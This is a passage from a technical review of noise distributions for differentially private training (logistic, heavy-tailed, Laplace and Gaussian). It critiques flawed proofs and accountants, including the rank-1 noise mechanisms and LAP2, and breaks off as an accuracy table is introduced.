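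1 / (1 + e^(−g_i/(sC))),

where s sets the amount of randomness. One gets exactly the same probabilities by adding noise from the logistic distribution with scale sC and then taking the sign. Logistic noise has a bell shape like the Gaussian and exponential tails like Laplace noise, and its standard deviation is about 1.81 times its scale.

Logistic noise is attractive because a record that shifts g_i by t changes the log-odds of a positive sign by t/(sC), whatever the value of g_i. With Gaussian noise, the same shift changes the log-odds more when g_i is further from zero, so an unlikely sign can be strong evidence about a record.

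Jang and colleagues calculate that logistic noise needs a standard deviation of 1.17, compared with 1.48 for the Gaussian, when q = 0.01, C = 1, ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and training runs for 10,000 steps. They then trained ten networks on MNIST at ε = 6.4. Logistic noise raised the test accuracy of nine networks by 1.0 to 3.3 points, for example from 96.5% to 98.7% for ResNet-18. It raised the accuracy of the tenth, a vision transformer, from 85.5% to 99.0%.

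However, Jang and colleagues account for the two kinds of noise differently. They calculate the privacy loss of logistic noise from the signs alone, but that of Gaussian noise from the entire noisy gradient, as if the attacker saw it before the signs were taken. For logistic noise, they also assume that sampling multiplies a record's influence by q in every step. The record actually has its full influence in a fraction q of the steps, which is much worse for privacy when the noise is low.

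Suppose, for example, that a record's influence spreads evenly over very many coordinates whose sums are otherwise near zero. The signs under logistic noise then reveal as much as an ordinary Gaussian release with a noise multiplier of 2s. At a standard deviation of 1.17, that multiplier is 1.29, well below the 1.48 that the budget requires, so the true ε is higher than 4. If we count only the signs for both distributions and handle sampling correctly, logistic noise needs a standard deviation of 1.34 in this case and Gaussian noise needs 1.18.

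The paper also contains a theorem that would allow 50 times as many training steps. Its proof uses the inequality log(e^x + e^(−x)) ≤ x²/50, which is false for every x below about 50. In their experiments, Jang and colleagues instead use a numerical calculation, which allows about 1.5 times as many epochs.

Jin and Dai (2025), in *Noisy SIGNSGD Is More Differentially Private Than You (Might) Think*, corrected the comparison. They calculated how much privacy discarding the magnitudes adds, and proved that when this gain is counted, Gaussian noise gives a smaller estimation error than logistic noise.

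The small-shift case suggests why. A sign leaks most when the true coordinate is near zero, and the leak there depends only on the height of the noise density at zero. That height also determines how much a small gradient raises the chance of getting the correct sign. Two noises with equal leakage therefore handle small gradients equally well and differ only on large ones. For a coordinate twice as large as the Gaussian's standard deviation, Gaussian noise gives the wrong sign 2.3% of the time, while logistic noise with the same height at zero gives it 3.9% of the time. Taking signs changes the problem but gives no clear reason to abandon the Gaussian.

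### Heavy-tailed noise without clipping

Stable distributions have much heavier tails than logistic or Laplace noise. A tail index τ between 0 and 2 (written α in most papers) sets how heavy they are. At τ = 2 the distribution is Gaussian, and for any smaller τ its variance is infinite. Interest in such noise came from learning theory, where several studies found it can help a model do well on new data and make a network easier to compress. It can also make the training error harder to reduce.

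Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy of Noisy (S)GD under Heavy-Tailed Perturbations*, gave the first privacy guarantee for gradient descent with this noise, for τ above 1. With n records, and with neighbours defined by replacing one record, they prove (0, δ)-privacy with

δ ≤ constant · log(n)/n.

The bound covers the final model, holds for any number of steps, and needs no gradient clipping. It changes only by a constant factor as the tails get heavier.

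The proof compares two training runs on neighbouring datasets. Under the assumptions, the loss pulls the parameters back whenever they drift far from the centre, so the starting point of each run has less and less effect. Replacing one record changes the distribution of a single step by an amount proportional to 1/n. This amount can grow with the size of the parameters, which is why other proofs need clipping, but here the pull makes very large parameters rare enough to offset that growth. Differences from early steps fade, so the total difference between the runs stays bounded.

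These assumptions replace clipping with restrictions on the loss and the data:

- The gradient may change only at a limited rate as the parameters change, and the effect of changing a record may grow at most linearly with the size of the parameters.
- Far from the centre, the loss must rise steeply enough to push the parameters back.
- The records must lie within a bounded distance of each other, at least with high probability.
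- The learning rate must be small enough. With random batches, either each batch contains nearly all the data or there is one setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero for every possible record.

Regularised linear and logistic regression on bounded data meet the first three conditions. A deep network's gradient contains products of the weights of several layers and can grow much faster than linearly, so the theorem doesn't generally apply.

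The guarantee is also weak for individual records. Its δ is log(n)/n, and even a smaller δ of 1/n allows an algorithm to publish one randomly chosen record in full.

The evidence on accuracy comes from two artificial problems with ten parameters each. In linear regression with 30,000 records and δ = 0.1, the required noise scale rose from 0.02 for the Gaussian to 0.05 at τ = 1.6. The test error grew as the tails got heavier, but it was similar to the Gaussian's for τ above 1.8. In logistic regression with 100,000 records and δ = 0.25, accuracy showed no clear trend.

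Both values of δ are thousands of times larger than 1/n. The regression test also used such strong regularisation that the best solution's coefficients are only about 2% of the size of the true ones, so a model that always predicts zero would do nearly as well. Şimşekli and colleagues conclude that heavy-tailed noise is a viable alternative to the Gaussian, but their experiments, which did not include a neural network, provide no evidence that it is better.

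The constant in the earlier bound depends strongly on the number of parameters d, as a partly overlapping team points out in a follow-up, *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities* (Dupuis, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2025). Ignoring the other constants and logarithms, δ grows like d^((1+τ)/2)/n, where n is the number of records. At τ = 1.8 and a million parameters, it takes about 250 million records to bring this below 1.

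Their analysis gives the first Rényi guarantees for this kind of training, but it assumes that a record's effect on the gradient is bounded, which in practice reintroduces clipping. For purely heavy-tailed noise, the Rényi divergence grows with the dimension d only as d^(1−τ/2), a factor of about 4 in the same example, although another quantity in the bound may also depend on d. Adding Gaussian noise as well removes the dependence on dimension, but the leading bound then contains only the scale of the Gaussian part, so the heavy-tailed part does not reduce the privacy budget.

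## Noise in very many dimensions: when the Gaussian cannot be beaten

In the training experiments so far, no other noise shape reliably beat the Gaussian. A theorem in *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (Wei, Bienstock and Polychroniadou, 2026) largely explains this. For a single release of a vector with very many coordinates, no additive noise with the same mean squared error gives better privacy than the Gaussian. An older argument based on Fisher information covers fewer kinds of noise, but it shows more directly why changing the shape stops helping and how much worse a non-Gaussian shape is.

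### Many tiny shifts add up to a Gaussian

For a single number, Gaussian noise wastes much of the (ε, δ) budget, while truncated Laplace noise uses almost all of it. In *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*, Dong, Su and Zhang (2021) found that a clever choice of noise cannot do the same for a long vector, because in many dimensions a large class of noise distributions all give the attacker the same problem.

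Laplace noise is an example of how this happens. Suppose C = 1 and one record's influence spreads evenly over a million coordinates, shifting each by 0.001. Each coordinate gets independent Laplace noise with density proportional to e^(−|x|/4). The privacy loss in one coordinate is then almost always either +0.00025 or −0.00025, with an average of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. By the central limit theorem, the sum of a million such losses is close to normal, with mean 0.031 and standard deviation 0.25. Gaussian noise with σ = 4 gives exactly this normal distribution of the loss. But the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.66, which is 41% larger for the same protection.

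The calculation works for any smooth noise density p. By the earlier small-shift formula, the average losses of the coordinates add up to C²·I(p)/2, however many coordinates there are, and the variance of the total is twice that. The noise therefore protects as well as Gaussian noise with variance 1/I(p), and its own variance can never be smaller than that. Integration by parts gives ∫ x·p′(x) dx = −1, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

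1 ≤ ∫ x²·p(x) dx · ∫ p′(x)²/p(x) dx = variance × I(p).

Equality requires p′/p to be proportional to x, which makes p Gaussian. The table shows the cost of other shapes, calculated from this product.

| Independent noise in each coordinate | Variance × Fisher information | Extra standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | none |
| Generalized Gaussian, β = 1.5 | 1.096 | 4.7% |
| Logistic | 1.097 | 4.7% |
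| Generalized Gaussian, β = 4 | 1.371 | 17% |
| Laplace | 2 | 41% |

Rinberg and colleagues left values of β above 2 out of their DP-SGD tests. The table suggests that these values would have done worse than the Gaussian with ℓ2 clipping and evenly spread gradients.

Dong and colleagues' theorem also covers noise whose coordinates depend on each other, such as the density proportional to e^(−‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length. With d coordinates, the product for this noise is (d + 1)/d, so at a million coordinates it is practically as good as the Gaussian. They conjecture that the same limit holds for every symmetric density whose logarithm is concave, under mild conditions. In their numerical examples, the true privacy curves were already close to the Gaussian limit in 30 dimensions.

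The limit does not apply when a record changes only one coordinate, because the other coordinates are then irrelevant and the shape of the noise matters as much as it does for a single number. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) traces such exceptions to the underlying theorem, which covers most directions but not all. For this reason, Dong and colleagues warn against using their result as a privacy guarantee.

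The exceptions matter much less for whether another noise can beat the Gaussian. A privacy guarantee has to hold for every direction in which a record might shift the sum, so a noise that does badly in most directions gives a poor guarantee even if it does well in a few. The good directions would help only if one could prove that real records never shift the sum in the others, but DP-SGD's analysis assumes only a bound on a clipped gradient's length.

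### The optimality theorem

Wei and colleagues drop the conditions on the density. Their theorem allows any additive noise, including noise with spikes, gaps or dependent coordinates, and uses the ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee. Let g(v) be the exact δ of Gaussian noise with variance v per coordinate, for fixed ε and C = 1. The proof has three parts.

1. **Make the noise symmetric.** Take any noise vector X and rotate it at random. This does not change its length, so the mean squared error stays the same. A rotated noise faces a shift of length 1 just as the original noise faces that shift turned the other way, and the worst-case δ already covers every direction. Averaging over rotations cannot make δ worse. It is therefore enough to study noise of the form X = RU, where U is a uniformly random direction and R is an independent random length.

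2. **Let the attacker measure the length.** In many dimensions, a shift of length 1 barely changes the length of the noise, so the attacker can read R off the output almost exactly. Once R is known, the component of the noise along the record's shift is close to normal, with variance R²/d. The attacker can then use the best test for Gaussian noise of that variance, which is to check whether the component lies below ½ − ε‖x‖²/d. Whatever the distribution of R, the true δ is therefore at least the average of g(R²/d), apart from an error that vanishes as d grows.

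3. **Show that varying the length does not help.** The mean squared error fixes the average of R²/d at some value v₀. If g were convex, Jensen's inequality would say at once that the average of g(R²/d) is at least g(v₀), which is the δ of the Gaussian. But g is not convex everywhere, so Wei and colleagues use a weaker condition. They show that, for small enough δ, the tangent to g at v₀ lies below the whole curve. Averaging along this tangent gives the same inequality.

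Varying the length of the noise can weaken privacy even when the average variance stays the same. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise needs a variance of 13.9. Suppose someone tosses a coin before the release and uses a variance of 7.0 on heads and 20.9 on tails, which gives the same average. On heads alone, δ is about 8 × 10⁻⁴, so the overall δ is at least 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times the permitted value. In many dimensions, Gaussian noise avoids this problem because its length hardly varies.

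For a fixed ε and a permitted δ no larger than a threshold δ⋆, there is a smallest Gaussian variance that meets the guarantee. The δ of any other additive noise with the same mean squared error as that Gaussian cannot stay below the permitted value as the dimension grows.

The threshold exists because δ can never exceed 1. Even releasing the vector with no noise gives a δ of at most 1, so if the permitted δ is large, it can be better to sometimes add no noise and otherwise add a lot. Geng and colleagues found the same effect for a single number. Wei and colleagues checked numerically that the theorem holds for δ up to at least 0.65 at ε = 1, 0.42 at ε = 4 and 0.29 at ε = 8, all far above any δ used in practice.

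### How far the theorem reaches into training

The theorem covers one release without sampling, while DP-SGD makes thousands of releases from sampled batches. The argument seems to carry over in outline. Conditional on its length, each noise vector still acts like Gaussian noise with some variance v. Over a long run without sampling, the average privacy loss per step matters most. For Gaussian noise this is 1/(2v), which is convex at every v > 0, so a varying length always raises it and no threshold is needed.

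With sampled batches and a small q, the relevant quantity was χ². For Gaussian noise it equals e^(1/v) − 1, which is also convex for every v, so in very many dimensions the Gaussian should again have the lowest χ² for its variance. The earlier bound, which holds in any dimension, allowed for a better shape that cut the standard deviation by up to 24% at σ = 1. This argument would rule out that improvement when d is large, but it is a sketch, not a proof, and χ² no longer determines the budget close to the privacy wall.

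Wei and colleagues also give no rate of convergence, so the theorem does not establish how many dimensions are enough. The main approximation in the proof treats one coordinate of a random direction as normal. In d dimensions, its error is at most about 0.14/d. For a million parameters that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is small compared with a δ of 10⁻⁵. For VaultGemma's billion parameters it is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly more than the model's certified δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a bound with an error of this size would be uninformative for that model. The relative error in the tail of the distribution is tiny at these dimensions, so a sharper proof would probably give the same answer.

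Using mean squared error is a more substantial limitation, because it counts noise in every direction as equally harmful. That may be wrong if the loss is much more sensitive to some parameters than to others. The best noise can differ under other measures. For example, the Gaussian's largest squared error in any coordinate grows like 2·ln(d), a factor of about 28 for a million coordinates. Dong and colleagues cite strong evidence that other noises keep this error bounded however large d is.

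Finally, "additive" means that the distribution of the noise does not depend on the data. Wei and colleagues leave data-dependent noise and mechanisms that do more than add noise as open problems.

### Better noise in few dimensions

The comparison is different for vectors with few coordinates. *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ2 Mechanism* (Joseph, Kulesza and Yu, 2025) studies noise with density proportional to e^(−‖x‖/θ), a version of Laplace noise for ℓ2 sensitivity. A shift of length C changes ‖x‖ by at most C, so the privacy loss never exceeds C/θ. With C = 1 and θ = 1, adding this noise gives privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.

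The ℓ2 mechanism's mean squared error is d(d + 1)θ², which grows with the square of the dimension d, while the Gaussian's grows in proportion to d. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian's error is 13.9d. The ℓ2 mechanism has lower error in up to 12 dimensions, even without using the permitted δ. Its error is 110 in ten dimensions, compared with the Gaussian's 139, but 420 in twenty, compared with 278. Using δ allows a smaller θ, which makes the two mechanisms perform about equally well in higher dimensions.

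Wei and colleagues place both noises in a larger family, which they call spherical generalized gamma noise. The direction is uniformly random, and the length r has a density proportional to

r^a · e^(−b·r^p).

The parameter a controls how often the noise is very short, p controls how fast the tail falls, and b sets the overall scale. When a = d − 1, setting p = 2 gives the Gaussian and setting p = 1 gives the ℓ2 mechanism.

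The exact δ for such noise can be computed with a one-dimensional integral, even though the noise is a vector. The privacy loss depends only on the length of the noise and the angle between the noise and the shift. For each length, the loss reaches ε at a single cut-off angle, so only the integral over length remains. If a is at most d − 1, the density falls steadily with distance from zero, and the largest shift is the worst case. Wei and colleagues also bound the error of the numerical integration, so their program returns a guaranteed upper limit on δ.

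To find the best member of the family, the program picks a trial mean squared error and searches over a and p for the smallest δ, adjusting b to match that error. If this δ meets the target, the program lowers the trial error, and otherwise it raises it. The program also searches for the δ at which the new noise has the largest advantage over the better of the Gaussian and the ℓ2 mechanism.

At ε = 0.1, the mean squared error was up to 15% lower than with either standard noise, equivalent to a standard deviation about 8% lower. The advantage shrank rapidly as the dimension grew. The 15% figure is the best case because the search picked the most favourable δ. Wei and colleagues present it as proof that better noise exists, not as a general recommendation. A δ of 10⁻³, which they describe as realistic, suits only very small datasets.

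They also provide a numerical accountant for repeated releases, like those for the Gaussian. In a test with the ℓ2 mechanism in ten dimensions, they made up to 32 releases with a total budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They needed less noise with the accountant than when they split the budget equally among the releases, and the difference grew with the number of releases.

This test compares two ways of accounting for the same noise and does not include the Gaussian. When there are many releases, each must reveal very little, and the Fisher information again determines which noise is better. In ten dimensions the product (d + 1)/d is 1.1, so the ℓ2 mechanism eventually needs 10% more mean squared error than the Gaussian.

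Training runs rarely have so few dimensions. Logistic regression on a table with ten numerical columns has eleven parameters, and recalibrating the confidence of a finished classifier may take only one or two. But retraining just the last layer of an image classifier with 512 features and ten classes involves 5,130 parameters. Splitting a large gradient into groups of ten coordinates and adding low-dimensional noise to each does not help, because one record can spread its influence over all the groups, and the limit of many tiny shifts then applies again. Even with ten parameters, the shape of the noise would matter much only in a short run, or at low noise with sampled batches. Wei and colleagues suggest that low-dimensional noise is better used for estimating the mean of a short vector, and say that any benefit for DP-SGD remains to be shown.

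### Claims of large gains in many dimensions

The theorem is a quick check on new proposals. If someone claims that a noise distribution has a far smaller mean squared error than the exactly calibrated Gaussian, for one release of a very long vector with the same ε and δ, the proof contains an error or uses extra information about the data. Two recent proposals fail this check.

Ji and Li (2023), in *Less is More*, propose drawing one random direction and adding a single normally distributed amount along it, which they call the rank-1 singular multivariate Gaussian mechanism. The expected squared length of this noise is 2/(εψ), where ψ depends on δ and the dimension d and approaches 1 as d grows. The Gaussian's expected squared length grows in proportion to d, so the claimed saving also grows with d. At d = 128, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the rank-1 noise would have an expected squared length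 of 501, while the exactly calibrated Gaussian needs about 25 million.

Ji and Li start from the fact that only the noise along a record's shift hides that shift, which also simplifies the analysis of Gaussian noise. But the shift's direction differs between pairs of neighbouring datasets, so the noise has to be large enough in every direction. A random direction in 128 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given shift. In the example, the noise along the shift has a standard deviation of only about 2, compared with 446 for the Gaussian. The method that Sommer and colleagues suggested for gradients fails for the same reason.

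Wei and colleagues found the error in Ji and Li's proof. The privacy loss compares how likely the same output is under each dataset. The two noise vectors that would produce that output differ by exactly the record's shift, so the first determines the second. The proof instead treats their directions as independent and nearly perpendicular.

Because rank-1 noise belongs to the spherical generalized gamma family, with a = 0 and p = 2, Wei and colleagues could compute its true δ. At d = 128 and a claimed δ of 10⁻⁵, the true δ was 0.81 for ε = 0.1 and 0.98 for ε = 1. Ji and Li allow only ε below 1/d, which is 0.0078 here, so these tests fall outside their range. But the mechanism also fails within that range. At ε = 0.005, averaging g(R²/d) over the random length gives a δ of about 0.40. The same average reproduces the exact value at ε = 0.1, so it is reliable at this dimension.

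Ji and Li compare their noise with the exactly calibrated Gaussian, but they use a formula that overstates how much noise the Gaussian needs. At ε = 0.005, the formula gives about 3.7 times the variance it actually needs. This error matters much less than the failed privacy guarantee, but it would have exaggerated the gain even if the mechanism had been private.

Noise can be confined to fewer dimensions when more is known about the data. *Differentially Private Multivariate Statistics with an Application to Contingency Table Analysis* (2022) considers statistics whose differences between neighbouring datasets all lie in a known, smaller subspace. Adding Gaussian noise only within that subspace gives the same guarantee, with the same σ, as adding it in every direction. The subspace must be fixed in advance and contain every possible difference, which a randomly drawn line does not.

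Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, revisited the same distribution with a new proof and at a larger scale. Their "product noise", which is again rank-1, multiplies a random direction by the absolute value of a normal variable. They drop the assumption that the two noise vectors are independent and claim a guarantee for every ε. In high dimensions at δ = 10⁻⁵, they report that the noise's expected squared length is about 1/127 of the Gaussian's.

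That figure uses the classical formula for the Gaussian. Against the exactly calibrated Gaussian at ε = 0.1, the claimed ratio is about 1/51, a smaller gain that still contradicts the optimality theorem. Liu and colleagues include the exactly calibrated Gaussian in their simulations and in several experiments.

The new proof also has a gap. In d dimensions, a sphere of radius r has an area proportional to r^(d−1), so noise of length r is spread over a much larger area when r is large. The density of product noise therefore contains a factor ‖x‖^(1−d). Liu and colleagues cancel the parts of the density that describe direction, and this factor disappears with them. It contributes

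(d − 1)·log(‖n′‖/‖n‖)

to the privacy loss, where n and n′ are the noise vectors that lead from the two datasets to the same output. In many dimensions this term makes up almost the whole loss. At ε = 0.1 and a typical length, it has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the loss exceeds ε in more than a third of outputs.

Short noise vectors are worse still. The absolute value of a standard normal variable falls below 0.1 about 8% of the time. The noise along the record's shift then has a standard deviation of less than 0.43 times the shift, so the record is easy to detect. Averaging g(R²/d) over all lengths gives a δ of about 0.21 at ε = 0.1, rather than 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues present concentrating the noise at short lengths as an advantage because it makes large noise vectors rarer, but the third part of the optimality proof shows why this variation in length harms privacy.

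The reported accuracies are consistent with noise that is too small. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on RCV1, a collection of news articles, and added noise once to the finished parameters. Product noise gave 74.5% accuracy at a nominal ε of 0.003, while the exactly calibrated Gaussian reached only 70.8% at an ε ten times larger. But the two noises did not meet their stated privacy levels equally well, so the comparison does not show that product noise offers a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

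For DP-SGD, Liu and colleagues tuned both methods to similar accuracy and compared the ε values. On MNIST, they reported an ε of 0.99 for product noise after 50 epochs, compared with 1.66 for Gaussian noise with a numerical accountant. On CIFAR-10, the values were 38.1 and 43.8 after 100 epochs. They attribute the modest gains to a loose composition rule, the only one they could apply to their noise. But that rule starts from the single-step guarantee, so the totals for product noise have no valid basis.

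They also ran attacks that use a trained model's outputs to infer whether a record was in the training data. On five datasets, the attacks scored 0.50 or 0.51 against both noises, where random guessing would score 0.5. These results cannot show that the two noises protect equally well, because the attacks failed against both. The worst-case attacker in the formal guarantee is much stronger and can measure the length of the noise directly.

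## Laplace noise with ℓ2 clipping: the LAP2 proposal

*Lap2* (2026), by Mohammady and colleagues, reports that image and language models trained with Laplace noise reach about the same accuracy as those trained with Gaussian noise, and sometimes higher, although Laplace noise should do worse in very high dimensions. The method, LAP2, keeps the usual ℓ2 clipping and uses a new privacy accountant. The accountant handles sampled batches incorrectly, and when the noise is low it can understate the privacy loss by a factor of a hundred or more.

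### Why Laplace noise came with ℓ1 clipping

Suppose a record shifts coordinate i of the gradient sum by x_i, and every coordinate gets independent Laplace noise with scale b. The privacy loss in coordinate i is then at most |x_i|/b. Adding these limits over all coordinates gives a guarantee with δ = 0:

ε = (|x₁| + … + |x_d|) / b.

The numerator is the ℓ1 norm of the shift, which can still reach C√d after ℓ2 clipping. With d = 1,000,000 parameters, the noise then has to be a thousand times larger than if the numerator were C.

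Clipping in the ℓ1 norm avoids the larger noise but removes most of the gradient. By Yang and colleagues' formula, the ℓ1 clipping region has about 1/9,000 of the volume of the ℓ2 region in ten dimensions, and this fraction shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

The factor √d is very pessimistic because it assumes that every coordinate reaches its largest loss at once. With b = 4C and a million equal shifts, the formula gives ε = 250. But the small losses mostly cancel, and by the earlier central limit argument their total is almost always below 1.

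Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024), in *Count on Your Elders*, turned this cancellation into a guarantee two years before LAP2. They treat the coordinates as separate releases and apply a composition theorem that allows each its own privacy level. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the ℓ1 and ℓ2 sensitivities and b is larger than Δ₁, Laplace noise is (ε, δ)-private with

ε = min{ Δ₁/b, (Δ₂/b)·(Δ₂/(2b) + √(2 ln(1/δ))) }.

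For a million parameters, b = 2,000C and δ = 10⁻⁵, the first expression is 0.5 and the second is 0.0024. The second depends only on the ℓ2 sensitivity, so it has no factor of √d.

Andersson and colleagues also show that Laplace noise can have a lower variance than Gaussian noise when δ is small enough, because the first expression does not depend on δ. For a large model, however, δ would have to be impractically small. The Gaussian variance grows with ln(1/δ) and the Laplace variance under the first expression grows with d, so with a million parameters δ would have to be below roughly 10^(−434,000). Their theorem also covers only one release without sampling, which leaves open how to do the privacy accounting for DP-SGD.

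### How the LAP2 accountant works

LAP2 extends the moments accountant, where a moment is the logarithm of the average of e^(λL) for one step and λ is a whole number. The calculation has five parts.

1. Compute the moment for a single coordinate. If the record shifts it by x, the moment is log Σ w_η·F(x, η), summed over η from 0 to λ + 1, with

   w_η = (λ+1 choose η) · (1 − q)^(λ+1−η) · q^η,

   F(x, η) = [ η·e^((η−1)x/b) + (η − 1)·e^(−ηx/b) ] / (2η − 1).

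   Here η is a counting index, not a learning rate.

2. Add the moments of all d coordinates.

3. Replace the unknown shifts by a fixed list that gives at least as large a sum as any gradient of length C:

   x_i = C·(√i − √(i−1)), for i = 1, …, d.

4. Multiply by the number of steps T and convert the result to (ε, δ), choosing the best λ.

5. Search for the smallest b that meets the budget.

F is the average of the η-th power of the density ratio between the shifted and unshifted noise. It equals 1 at η = 0 and η = 1, and grows as η increases beyond 1. The expression matches Mironov's formula for the Rényi divergence of Laplace noise, which *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2025) also uses. The formula for the moment is therefore correct for a model with a single parameter.

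The third part relies on majorisation, a way of comparing how unevenly two lists of numbers are spread. One list dominates another if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. The sum of the coordinate moments is Schur-convex, meaning it does not fall when the same total is spread less evenly, and it also grows with every entry. A dominating list therefore gives at least as large a sum of moments.

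Mohammady and colleagues find such a list by using the fact that the k largest entries of a vector of length C add up to at most C√k. The first k entries of the fixed list add up to exactly this limit for every k, so the list begins with C, 0.41C, 0.32C and 0.27C. No clipped gradient can have these entries, because the squared length of the list is about C²·(1 + ¼ ln d), or 4.5C² for a million parameters, and clipping limits the squared length to C². The list is a deliberate overestimate, and this step of the proof is sound.

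Yang and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, had already published the same accountant in *PLRV-O* in 2025.

The search in the last part looks for the largest C/b within the privacy budget, so a larger clipping threshold C requires a proportionally larger noise scale b, just as it does with Gaussian noise. Mohammady and colleagues nevertheless present LAP2's ability to support larger thresholds as an advantage over the Gaussian.

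### All coordinates share one batch

The error is in the second part. Rényi divergences add up when coordinates have independent noise, so the sum would be correct with full batches. With sampled batches, the coordinates also share a random event, because the record shifts all of them if it is in the batch and none if it is absent. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) applies the sampling mixture to a mechanism's whole output, here the whole gradient vector.

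The correct moment follows in two lines. Let R be the density ratio for the whole vector. The moment is the logarithm of the average of (1 − q + qR)^(λ+1) over unshifted noise. The binomial theorem expands this into powers of R, and because the noise is independent across coordinates, the average of R^η is the product of the F(x_i, η). This gives

exact: log Σ_η w_η · Π_i F(x_i, η),

LAP2: Σ_i log Σ_η w_η · F(x_i, η).

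The weight w_η is the probability of getting η heads in λ + 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The exact expression is thus the logarithm of an average of products, while LAP2 takes the logarithm of a product of averages. Since F never falls as η grows, none of the factors does either, and Chebyshev's association inequality then implies that the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. For the same shifts, LAP2's value therefore never exceeds the exact one.

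A small example gives the size of the gap. Take q = 0.01, d = 100 and C/b = 3, and let the record shift every coordinate equally, by C/10. For λ = 1 only the term with η = 2 matters, and its weight is 0.0001. Each coordinate has F = (2e^0.3 + e^(−0.6))/3 = 1.0828. The product of a hundred such factors is about 2,860, so the exact moment is

log(0.9999 + 0.0001 × 2,860) ≈ 0.25.

LAP2's sum for the same shifts is 100 × log(1 + 0.0001 × 0.0828), or 0.0008. Replacing the shifts with the dominating list raises it to about 0.002, which is still too small by a factor of more than 100.

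LAP2's sum would be correct if each coordinate drew its own batch. The record would then shift about one of 100 coordinates at each step, and an attacker would see one weak signal among 99 coordinates of pure noise. In real training, all the coordinates share a batch, so the record shifts all 100 of them together in about one step in 100, and the attacker can combine the signals.

The error carries through to the final budget. In the same example, LAP2's moment for one step never exceeds λ·Σ_i log(1 − q + q·e^(x_i/b)), which is 0.508λ. With a large enough λ, the accountant would therefore give ε = 0.51 for any positive δ. We can find the true δ by inverting Steinke's subsampling formula, which shows that an ε of 0.51 after sampling corresponds to 4.21 before it. Without sampling, the total loss is close to that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.35, for which δ is about 0.35 at ε = 4.21. Multiplying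 by q gives a true δ of about 0.0035, which is 350 times a typical target of 10⁻⁵.

With more noise, the overestimate in the dominating list can outweigh the error at low λ. The table compares the two moments for q = 0.01 and 100 equal shifts, using the dominating list to compute LAP2's value.

| C/b | λ | Exact moment | LAP2's moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00016 | 0.00019 |
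| 1 | 9 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 19 | 33 | 0.04 |

At C/b = 1, LAP2's value is large enough for λ = 1 but too small for λ = 9, and by λ = 19 it does not show the privacy wall at all. The wall appears when the product of the F factors becomes large enough to outweigh the small weight q^η, and LAP2's formula never multiplies those factors together. Mohammady and colleagues count it as a strength that their accountant can use thousands of moments, while the Gaussian's optimum lies at low ones, but at low noise part of that apparent advantage comes from this error.

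No published correction of this step appears to exist. A draft reply to reviewers, *Rebuttal for PoPETs 2025.4 Submission #221*, concerns an earlier version of LAP2 that, unlike the later one, raised small gradient coordinates before clipping. One reviewer doubted that this version was private at all. The team conceded that a theorem had been stated incorrectly and announced an amended proof. The draft has placeholders such as "Table X", so it is weak evidence of what the team finally changed. It also does not discuss the later accountant.

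### A correct accountant for the same noise

The repair is short and relies mainly on results that are ten years old. When Laplace noise has scale b, shifting the release by x gives a privacy loss of at most x/b. As Harrison and Manurangsi recount, Bun and Steinke proved in 2016 that any release with this limit on its privacy loss has a Rényi divergence of order α of at most α·x²/(2b²). For Laplace noise, Harrison and Manurangsi sharpened the bound to α·(u + e^(−u) − 1), where u = x/b, and no smaller multiple of α works for every order. The two bounds are nearly equal when u is small.

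Bounds of this form add up over independent releases, as *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows, and Gaussian noise meets its own bound exactly at every order. Adding over the coordinates gives at most α·C²/(2b²), whatever the number of parameters. In terms of F,

Π_i F(x_i, η) ≤ e^(η(η−1)C²/(2b²)).

Substituting this into the exact moment gives the standard formula for sampled Gaussian noise, with σ = b/C. Someone training with Laplace noise and ℓ2 clipping can therefore use an ordinary Rényi accountant for the Gaussian, with b/C as the noise multiplier. This gives a valid guarantee without a factor of √d, a dominating list or a sum over millions of parameters.

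In the example with C/b = 3, this bound gives a first moment of 0.59. The exact value is 0.25 for 100 coordinates and approaches 0.59 as the same shift spreads over more of them, so a sharper bound of this kind would help very little in a large model. Lebeda and colleagues found that for sampled Laplace noise, the worst case for one step may not be the worst over many steps. Numerical accountants, which work with the full distribution of the privacy loss, therefore have to track the addition and the removal of a record separately over the whole run and take the larger δ.

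Laplace noise with scale b has a standard deviation of √2·b, so it still has the 41% penalty already found for high dimensions, even with the correct accountant.

LAP2's own accountant is unsafe at low noise, but at high noise it is more conservative than this. The moments at high noise depend on the squared length of the shift, which the dominating list overstates by a factor of about 1 + ¼ ln d. The noise's standard deviation must therefore grow by the square root of this factor, on top of the √2. LAP2 should need a standard deviation about 2.7 times the Gaussian's for a network with 26,000 parameters, and about 3.4 times for one with 125 million.

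### Accuracy in the experiments

Mohammady and colleagues compared LAP2 to Gaussian noise and to ordinary Laplace noise with ℓ1 clipping. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The table gives some of the test accuracies in percent.

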